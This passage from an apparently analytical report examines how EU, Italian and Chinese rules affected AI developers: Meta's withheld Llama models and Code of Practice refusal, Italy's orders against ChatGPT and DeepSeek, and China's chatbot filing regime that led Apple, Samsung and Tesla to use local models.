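Meta's duties for Llama 4 would be fairly light in any case. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters used for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of training tokens. Scout uses 17 billion parameters per token, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* puts Scout's training data at about 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²), or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold at which the Act presumes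 systemic risk.

Llama 4 is unlikely to qualify for the open-source exemption, which would remove most of the paperwork. The Commission accepts narrow, non-discriminatory licence restrictions meant to protect safety or fundamental rights. Meta could defend its ban on using Llama for weapons on those grounds, but it would struggle to defend its ban on everyone based in the EU. That ban weakens Meta's claim to the exemption for any European use it still permits.

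None of this has been urgent for Meta. It released Llama 4 four months before the Act's duties began, so it has until August 2027 to comply.

### The assistant's launch and the return to training

Meta AI, the company's assistant, reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch. Europeans at first got a text chatbot without the image features available in the United States. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on data from its EU users.

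The company soon returned to its original plan. In April 2025, it announced that it would train on EU adults' public posts and their conversations with the assistant, and it started in late May. The Irish privacy regulator, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, said Meta had responded to its recommendations with clearer notices, an easier objection form, a longer notice period, and measures to filter the training data and make it harder to identify people. A German court refused a consumer group's request to block the training.

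Both sides had compromised. Meta got the data it wanted about a year late, and users got better safeguards than they would have had in June 2024. But the exclusion in the Llama licence outlasted the dispute. Meta's FAQ still listed it in 2026, on a page that also advertised the company's newer Muse models.

### Kaplan's refusal

On 18 July 2025, Meta's global affairs chief Joel Kaplan announced that the company would not sign the Code of Practice. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote on LinkedIn. He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

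Kaplan also pointed to a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" (TipRanks (2025)). The letter showed that unease went beyond American technology companies, but its signatories wanted more time before the law applied, which is different from objecting to a particular measure in the Code.

His complaint about overreach has some substance. For example, the Act's recitals accept either internal or independent outside testing, while the Code usually requires outside testing, which the industry had objected to. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because the Code is more specific than the Act and the Commission promised signatories a more predictable process.

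Other developers reached a different conclusion about the same text. OpenAI had already said it would sign. In remarks to Reuters quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company was likely to sign and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

Unlike most of those companies, Meta published its models' weights. A developer that does this cannot monitor how people use a model or withdraw it after an incident, so promises about what happens after release are harder to keep. Kaplan reportedly made the broader argument that the rules would "throttle" AI development in Europe.

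Meta risked little at the time by refusing to sign the Code. The Commission could not fine anyone for another year, and Meta had two years to bring its existing models into compliance. It did not release its next flagship model until April 2026. A company that expected to release a frontier model in Europe in autumn 2025 would have had more reason to seek the AI Office's goodwill.

### Complying without the Code

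Meta still has to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 55. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents model developers in the EU, so he has seen this supervision closely. If he is right, Meta still largely has to meet the Code's standard despite refusing to sign.

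Meta and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about what that standard includes. Meta's own safety policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Code adds harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Article 55 does not list particular dangers, so Meta could argue that the Act does not require it to examine all four. The AI Office could reply that the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation and that Meta's largest competitors have accepted the longer list.

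The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions under Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Meta, or any other company that receives such a request, must explain its methods to the regulator but not to the public.

An investigation could take years. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Outsiders could therefore infer little from a quiet first few months about whether the AI Office was satisfied.

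The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, which for Meta would be about $6.8 billion. This estimate assumes annual revenue of about $225 billion, four times the $56.31 billion Meta reported for the first quarter of 2026.

### The code that Meta did sign

On 28 July 2026, Meta said it was signing a different EU code, on marking AI-generated content. This code supports Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to make AI-generated images, audio, video and text identifiable as such. It does not cover dangerous capabilities or training data, so Meta could sign it without changing its position on the Code of Practice.

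According to PPC Land (2026), signatories promise to add signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, audio and video. They also promise to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and to offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether content came from their systems. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the law's marking duty.

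The code has one section for companies that supply AI systems and another for those that publish the output. As of 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed Meta only under the first. Meta has therefore promised to make its output detectable by machines, but has not joined the commitments on visible labels for deepfakes and certain published texts. Any legal duty to label still applies to Meta.

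Meta had reasons to accept this code. It had been labelling AI-generated content since 2024, so the code built on existing work. Signing also saves a company more trouble than it does under the rules for general-purpose models, because non-signatories must prove their methods adequate to authorities in different member states, whereas the AI Office alone supervises the general-purpose rules. Even so, Markus Reinisch, who runs Meta's public policy in Europe, warned that too many labels could end up "overwhelming people" and add to the regulatory burden.

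A developer can meet these commitments without retraining its model. It can add a watermark to a finished image, and watermark text by slightly adjusting which words the model picks, in a pattern that a detector recognises. Meta could restrict either method to Europe, but a worldwide watermark would be more useful because images cross borders so easily.

### Muse in Europe

In 2026, Meta replaced Llama with a family of models called Muse and became less willing to publish its weights. It withheld the weights of the first Muse Spark in April but published those of a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. In September it still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, without saying whether it would publish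 the weights.

Releasing or withholding the weights of a frontier model probably makes almost no difference to Meta's obligations under the AI Act, although Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, writes that this choice determines them. The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and a model that rivals the best from OpenAI and Anthropic has very likely passed the computing threshold for systemic risk. The Act therefore gives Meta little reason to release or withhold its flagship's weights, but a good reason to publish smaller models under a properly open licence.

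Meta also built a product on these models, the Muse agent, which can book trips or buy things for its users. It launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the EU on 7 December, 90 days later. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain got it about two weeks before the EU. Britain, which is outside the EU, therefore waited roughly 76 days, so EU law alone can explain at most the last two weeks of the EU's delay. Privacy law may have caused some of the shared delay, since British and EU rules are similar, but a country-by-country rollout would produce the same dates.

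EU users can choose what the agent may read in their connected accounts and, separately, whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models (GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026)). If Meta offers the second choice because of European privacy law, the law has a small effect on later training because it reduces the number of conversations Meta can use.

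### Why Meta held the models back

Real legal uncertainty best explains Meta's original decision in 2024. Regulators had just interrupted its training plans and had not said when they would finish their questions. Meta treated Britain differently under almost the same law, which suggests that it was reacting to the regulators' conduct rather than to European privacy rules themselves. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that Meta also withdrew generative AI models from Brazil after a data protection ruling there.

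Legal uncertainty does not explain why the exclusion lasted. By the end of May 2025, Meta was running its assistant in the EU and training on Europeans' posts with the Irish regulator's knowledge. It had much less reason to fear the law than a year earlier, yet it left the Llama restriction in place.

Withholding the models would have been more useful as a bargaining move if Meta had lifted the restriction in return for a concession. The company did use the decision to make a political point, and Kaplan used similar language when he refused the Code. But Meta did not release the missing models in Europe when it was able to resume training. Perhaps it wanted to keep some pressure on for later disputes, of which it has many. An ageing free model would give it little leverage, though, in a case like that of June 2026, when the Commission ordered it to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots during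 an investigation (Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026)).

The models' low value to Meta better explains why the restriction persisted. Meta earned little from European programmers who downloaded Llama, so it had little reason to pay lawyers to review a restriction that harmed other people's businesses more than its own. Meta did release its own products in Europe. Its assistant arrived late, and the Muse agent, which has paid subscriptions, took three months to arrive.

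The long delay to the assistant counts against a purely financial explanation, because Meta expected AI to make its apps more attractive and earns a great deal from those apps in Europe. Legal doubt probably started both delays. Meta then worked to resolve that doubt for its own product but not for a model it was giving away.

### What changed in the training

European authorities did change Meta's training in one respect. Meta trained Llama 4 partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on conversations with Meta AI. It released the model before it resumed training on EU users' posts, so those posts should be missing from the model it gave the rest of the world. When that training resumed in 2025, it came with filtering and an objection form, which also affect the training data for later models, wherever Meta sells them.

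These changes affect training, the deepest of the five levels at which a rule can act, but they are small. Public posts were one source of data among several, and most of the European posts became available again after a year. The changes also came from privacy regulators, who have authority over data that Meta collects from its European users. A developer without a social network in Europe would have had no such data to lose.

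The decisions about release and the two codes had narrower effects. The licence clause gave Europeans fewer rights to the same Llama weights everyone else received. The marking code covers a finished model's output. Article 55 could have a larger effect on Muse if the AI Office found Meta's safety tests or security inadequate. Withdrawing the model would now also lose Meta a product in Europe.

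## Italy's blocking orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The Garante, the Italian authority that enforces the GDPR, has ordered the developers of ChatGPT and DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. In 2023, OpenAI changed ChatGPT and brought it back to Italy after about four weeks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek replied in 2025 that European law did not apply to it, and the order against it still stood in 2026.

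### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have shown them the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including up to 440 people in Italy. The Garante began investigating after press reports of the bug, but most of its objections concerned how ChatGPT normally worked.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, gives four grounds for the emergency order of 30 March 2023:

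- OpenAI had not properly told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own minimum age was 13.

The Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It did not order the company to take ChatGPT offline, but a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI geoblocked the country. Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

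OpenAI had 20 days to respond to the Garante and immediately said it would cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI executives met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. It had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis. It also had to correct false information about people, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible, and ask Italian users their age. The other two conditions, which had separate deadlines, were a plan for stricter age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media.

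OpenAI could limit many of these changes to Italy. For example, it had to offer the tools for objecting to data processing and correcting data "at least" to people connecting from there. None of the conditions required the company to retrain or delete a model. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline (Fortune (2023)).

### What OpenAI changed, and where

OpenAI extended some of the changes beyond Italy. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the company gave additional information to Europeans and, in some cases, to people outside Europe. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes a "welcome back" page for Italy and an opt-out form for all European users.

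| Change | Where it applied | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice about the use of personal data in training | Readable worldwide | None |
| "Legitimate interest" as the legal basis for training | Europe, since this is a GDPR concept | None |
| Form for objecting to the use of personal data or asking for its deletion | Europe | Possible, for people who used it |
| Form for keeping chats out of training | Europe | Yes, for people who used it |
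| "Welcome back" page with an age question | Italy | None |
| Date of birth at sign-up | Italy at least | None |
| Age checks by an outside company | Italy | None |
| Notices in newspapers | Italy | None |

The age checks were the most elaborate change. OpenAI hired Yoti, a specialist company, to let users prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a small temporary charge to a credit card. In a 2026 assessment, the Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with "concrete changes to a product used by hundreds of millions", including age verification. But OpenAI's own assessment of the Yoti system describes it as only for users in Italy.

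The effect on training was small. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. It said it could not exclude all personal information in advance because its models needed such information to learn how language works. The chat opt-out only kept some users' conversations out of the later training that refines a model, and OpenAI had already created an online form for this purpose in February 2023, before the ban.

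Choosing "legitimate interest" as its legal basis also helped OpenAI carry on as before. Consent, the other basis the Garante would accept, would have required OpenAI to get people's agreement before using their data. Under legitimate interest, it could use the data unless they objected.

OpenAI reported other measures affecting its training data, such as filtering out personal data and letting website owners block its crawler, the program that collects pages. Both could affect a model sold worldwide. The Garante counted the limits on personal data in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine, but it had not made either measure a condition of ChatGPT's return. OpenAI said it had tried to minimise personal data from the beginning, so it may not have introduced the filtering because of the ban.

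### The fine and the appeal

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's 2023 turnover, in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. Of this, €9 million was for three related failings: OpenAI gave too little information about data use, could not prove that it had chosen a legal basis before it started training, and did not check users' ages. Another €320,000 was for not reporting the bug to the Garante.

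The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the fine, was for failings in the information campaign. OpenAI had placed notices in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, without first agreeing the content with the Garante as the conditions required. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign across radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine, but it appealed. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's decision.

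The ruling, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depends on which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the member state where a company has its main or only EU office leads on cases affecting several countries. OpenAI had registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings in January 2024 but did not issue the fine until November.

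The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before February 2024. It had sent Ireland only the complaint about false information, because it considered that violation ongoing. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. European regulators had agreed in 2019 that an unfinished case moves to the new lead authority, and other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

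The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress in an analysis reported by PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI's new privacy policy, dated 15 December 2023, took effect on the same day as the Irish recognition, which suggests that the company had settled on the date before the Garante notified it of the charges. The suspicion of gaming is still understandable, because Ireland's takeover came 20 days after that notification.

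The ruling makes a block more useful than a fine for a national regulator. The judge noted that any national authority may still take provisional measures in an emergency. The 2023 ban worked in a month, while the fine took 20 months to impose and was overturned on appeal.

### How the suspension affected Italian programmers

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the suspension to measure how losing ChatGPT affects programmers. They studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italian users' activity after the ban with the change among Austrian and French users over the same days.

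Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days, about half the average of 2.4%. The drop disappeared over the next three business days. These users' total activity did not fall measurably, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper that reported the halving of output with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reaches a different conclusion. It covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison and measures output more broadly. Experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two business days of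 the block, and the quality of their output improved. One explanation is that beginners had been losing more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than they saved with its help.

Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. The studies may disagree because they chose different programmers or measured output differently, but none of their results supports a claim of lasting damage. The results also concern the loss of only one product, since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also uses OpenAI's technology, and rival chatbots remained available in Italy.

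Some Italians got round the block. The 2023 paper found more searches for VPNs and more use of Tor, software that hides a user's location, than expected from trends in other EU countries. The 2024 version calls its evidence "tentative". *Beyond Code* also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and then returned to normal. Search data cannot show how many people got round the block, but if many did, the studies understate the effect of actually losing ChatGPT.

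Evasion makes a block cheaper for residents but less effective, and a VPN could later get an Italian teenager past the age checks too.

### The order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China (Garante Privacy's *IA*). According to Security Affairs' *Italy's data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*, the Garante also asked about training, web scraping and the information given to users, and gave DeepSeek 20 days to reply.

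DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer wholly insufficient (Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)) and banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data on 30 January, two days after asking its questions.

The Garante had the better argument, because DeepSeek had put its app in Italian app stores and let people in Italy open accounts. DeepSeek's position still had some basis. Under the GDPR's recitals, a foreign company does not offer a service to Europeans just because they can open its website, and DeepSeek had neither advertised in Italy nor translated its terms into Italian.

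Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists DeepSeek's violations: it had not answered the main questions, its privacy policy was incomplete and only in English, and it had no representative in the EU. The Garante also treated the storage of data in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules. It made the ban "definitive", whereas OpenAI's had been provisional, and set no conditions for lifting it. However, it also opened an investigation that could lead to further decisions.

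The order had little visible effect. DeepSeek had withdrawn the app before receiving the order, and when the Garante checked on 30 January, registered users could still log in through the website. In December, another Italian authority described the web chat as accessible from Italy, after its officials tried it on the 10th and received an answer in Italian.

DeepSeek's models were also free to download and modify, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. The order did not forbid Italian companies from running the models on their own servers, which they could do without sending DeepSeek any data.

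### The case over false answers

The officials who questioned the chatbot worked for the AGCM, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. In April 2025 it opened a separate case because it suspected that DeepSeek did not adequately warn users about "hallucinations", the false or invented statements that AI models produce. DeepSeek showed its warning, "Generated by AI, for reference only", in English even to people writing in Italian.

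This time DeepSeek negotiated. It filed proposals through a Milan law firm in September (AGCM's *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"* (2025)), attended a hearing, and revised its offer in November. AGCM accepted the commitments on 16 December and made them binding without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law (AGCM 2025). Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported the closure in January.

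DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian on the sign-up page and below the chat box, and further warnings in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. It also agreed to translate its terms of use and show them to anyone with an Italian IP address. The AGCM said this would be the site's first adaptation to a particular country. DeepSeek had 90 days to make the changes. If it breaks these commitments, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million.

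DeepSeek also promised to remove poor-quality data before pre-training, use specialised questions and answers in later training to reduce hallucinations, and connect its models to reliable, up-to-date sources. Customers everywhere would benefit if it made these changes to its main models.

The AGCM probably deserves little credit for these training plans. DeepSeek had already told the authority that it was continually improving its training data, and every developer wants its models to make fewer mistakes. DeepSeek set no target for reducing hallucinations, so the AGCM would find it hard to prove that the company had broken its promise. The Italian banners are a smaller change, but DeepSeek probably would not have added them without the case.

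In April 2026, Reuters reported that Mistral and a Turkish company had also agreed to permanent warnings. DeepSeek's commitments were therefore similar to those of Mistral, a European competitor with much more to lose in Italy.

### Why OpenAI adapted and DeepSeek did not

OpenAI probably had the rest of Europe in mind when it decided how to respond to Italy. It was planning a European business, having introduced a paid subscription in February 2023, and had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy by March. Other regulators might also have followed the Garante, since the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the order.

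DeepSeek had much less to lose. Its chatbot was free and it did not advertise in Italy, so it may have lost some users but little direct revenue by leaving the Italian app stores.

Having a company's assets and staff within reach explains less of a regulator's leverage than it might seem. When the Garante acted against OpenAI, the company had no office in Italy, and its Irish subsidiary was six days old. The Garante could have seized little, if anything, but OpenAI was about to put staff and money into Europe and would have begun with an unresolved ban. DeepSeek told the AGCM that it had no offices outside China. It remained legally exposed to every data protection authority in the EU, though none could easily collect a fine.

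The two orders also had different requirements. The Garante gave OpenAI a list of notices and forms that the company could prepare in under three weeks. It gave DeepSeek no list, and a full remedy might have required moving Italians' data out of China, at considerable expense for a free service. The companies' conduct partly explains this difference, since the Garante wrote OpenAI's conditions after the company offered to cooperate, whereas DeepSeek denied that the law applied.

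The AGCM case suggests that DeepSeek's willingness to cooperate depended heavily on the remedy sought. Within a year of telling the Garante that it was not in the Italian market, DeepSeek promised to detect Italian users and show them terms in Italian. It still had no office in Europe, but the AGCM was asking mainly for banners and a translation. The AGCM also gave DeepSeek months to negotiate, so the slower process may partly explain the company's change of attitude.

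Asian governments used short blocks in a similar way in January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised deepfakes. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block it (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). Malaysia suspended Grok on 11 January and restored it nearly two weeks later (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* reports that Indonesia followed around the end of the month, after X gave a written commitment to prevent misuse. Like OpenAI, X and xAI regained access by promising safeguards. xAI also told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude all pornographic content, which suggests that at least the Philippines would get a different version.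 Authorities around the world were objecting to the same images, so any change xAI made to Grok worldwide would be hard to attribute to the two blocks.

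## China's filing rules and the local versions of foreign products

China requires companies to get approval before they release a chatbot, whereas Italy acted against chatbots that were already available. Anyone offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and show that its answers are politically acceptable. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Cao (2026), in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*. Apple, Samsung and Tesla have turned to Chinese models for products they sell in China. There is no sign that any leading American developer has changed its main model to meet the Chinese rules.

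### How a chatbot gets permission

China's basic rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to that public, such as one that uses the model only internally or sells it only abroad.

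Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values". They must prevent content that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image, as well as pornography, discrimination and false information. If a chatbot produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report it to the authorities.

A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs approval, and regulators apply this to public chatbots generally. The provider has to complete three procedures:

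- The algorithm filing, which began with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and expanded to AI-generated content in 2023, as 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026) of the law firm Han Kun explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.
- A security assessment of the training data, the model and the safeguards.
- The generative AI filing, which goes through the local cyberspace office to the CAC. The Measures do not mention this filing by name. Regulators developed it from the assessment requirement.

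The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that staff from the CAC's local offices were also putting batches of questions to models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

A company needs only a local registration if its product calls a model that someone else has filed. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the full filing and 435 applications had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services and 46 applications for January and February, and a later notice from the same source adds 72 and 49 for March and April. The totals by the end of April 2026 were therefore 868 filed services and 530 registered applications.

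The CAC also polices products after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly from the law firm Merits & Tree. China has the regulatory capacity that Bradford considers necessary for leverage.

### What the model has to pass

The detailed tests are in a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally only recommended, but it was written to support the filing process, so a company seeking approval has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it.

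The standard lists 31 risks: eight of political and other prohibited content, nine of discrimination, five of commercial violations, seven of infringing individuals' rights, and two of inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None deals specifically with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model, two risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to examine.

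The company prepares three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The refusal rates in the table come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor, which says testers sample 300 questions from each refusal bank.

| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the risks |
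| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question. The third question bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, and the model may refuse at most 15 of the 300 sampled. The content test also penalises answers that break the political rules.

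The standard also requires developers to sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and bars them from using any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must then filter all the data before training.

The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so the developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers and cannot rely on a filter that hides bad ones from users. On paper, this condition of market access reaches training, the deepest of the five levels. But CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

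### Services offered from abroad

Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, if a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. The drafters added this article to the final version and dropped a proposed fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to the Library of Congress (2023). China therefore relies far more on controlling access than on fines when dealing with foreign developers.

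The Measures do not ban foreign models outright, but they require companies to use underlying models from lawful sources and to follow the separate laws on foreign investment. The February 2024 technical document was stricter. It required companies building on someone else's model to choose one already filed with the authorities. Because no American chatbot was on the list, a foreign phone or car maker that needed a model had to choose a Chinese one or get its own approved.

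### Apple's search for a partner

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. Some of the features use Apple's own models, and users can also send requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Apple needed a different arrangement in China because ChatGPT was not available there.

Apple first chose Baidu, but Baidu's models fell short of Apple's standards, according to Business Recorder's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring AI features for iPhones*. Apple then considered Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and rejected DeepSeek because it had too few experienced staff to support such a large customer. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had picked his company.

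Besides supplying its Qwen model, Alibaba was building an on-device system to analyse and modify the output of Apple's own models and censor it where necessary, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025). TechNode reported that code in a test version of iOS 27 later referred to a required "security mechanism", provided by a local company, that would download and update itself. This closely matches the national standard, which requires on-device models to have a keyword filter that updates whenever the device goes online.

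Apple Intelligence took a long time to get approval in China. It briefly went live there in March 2026, before Apple had permission (The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*). On 15 July, the CAC cleared seven AI services for phones, including Apple's, the first time it had approved models made specifically for smartphones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple also needed permits from the industry ministry to add Alibaba's models to its phones, and received them by mid-October (*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026)).

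Developers could test the features from 4 November. By 1 December Apple had issued a third test version, and the public release was still due that month, according to Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

In Apple's AI features for China, Qwen has the role that ChatGPT has elsewhere. Users can consult it through Siri, the writing tools and the camera, and their phones ask permission before sending it anything (China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026)). The other features, such as live translation and email summaries, run on Apple's own models (Constantin's *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (2026)). Chinese users, like iPhone owners in the EU, do not get Siri AI.

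Apple may have changed more than the optional chatbot. It trained a language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support, according to three unnamed people quoted in *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Reuters could not establish how this model would work alongside Qwen. If the report is right, Chinese rules led a foreign company to train a separate model. Splitting a product this early in development is expensive, which was supposed to encourage companies to make a single worldwide version, but this model is only for China. The Chinese requirements apply only to devices bought in China, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, and an iPhone bought elsewhere keeps the original version.

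### Samsung and Tesla

Samsung made a similar substitution earlier and with less difficulty. The Chinese version of its Galaxy S24, launched in January 2024, used Baidu's Ernie model for features such as summarising text. Phones sold elsewhere used Google's Gemini, which Google did not have to change.

The CAC registered Samsung's on-device AI service on the same day as Apple's (MLex, *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout*, 2026). That month, Merits & Tree reported that several of Samsung's top phones would carry MiniCPM, a small model from the Chinese company ModelBest. ModelBest also helped draft the national standard.

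Tesla replaced the model behind its voice assistant for the Chinese market. Its August 2025 terms of use for China named ByteDance's Doubao for commands such as setting the temperature, and DeepSeek for conversation. Tesla had begun offering xAI's Grok in its American cars a month earlier, and there is no sign that xAI altered Grok for China.

Tesla could not easily replace its driver-assistance software. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send driving videos abroad for training, and that the US government would not let it train the system in China. Tesla therefore used videos of Chinese streets from the public internet. Controls on exporting data and technology, not the filing rules for chatbots, affected how Tesla trained the system.

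### Why the foreign models stayed the same

China's content rules would make a model worse for most customers elsewhere. An American student or a European newspaper that asks about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square wants an accurate answer. A developer that gave everyone the Chinese version would lose sales and face accusations of censoring Americans for Beijing. Safety testing or better security might reassure foreign buyers, but political censorship would not.

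Keeping a separate Chinese version is cheap for companies that sell phones and cars, because they already make regional versions of their software. Apple had designed its system to let users call on an outside chatbot, so it could offer Qwen in China and ChatGPT in America without asking OpenAI to change anything. The Chinese procedure also gives companies a reason to substitute an approved model, since using one spares them the full filing.

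Substitution works only if a domestic model is good enough. Apple's experience with Baidu shows that this was not guaranteed in 2024, but Apple soon had several other Chinese developers to choose from. If a country without capable developers imposed rules that foreign companies refused to follow, its residents would have no equivalent product, and their complaints might force the government to relax the rules. Chinese officials faced much less of this pressure because hundreds of millions of people were using domestic services.

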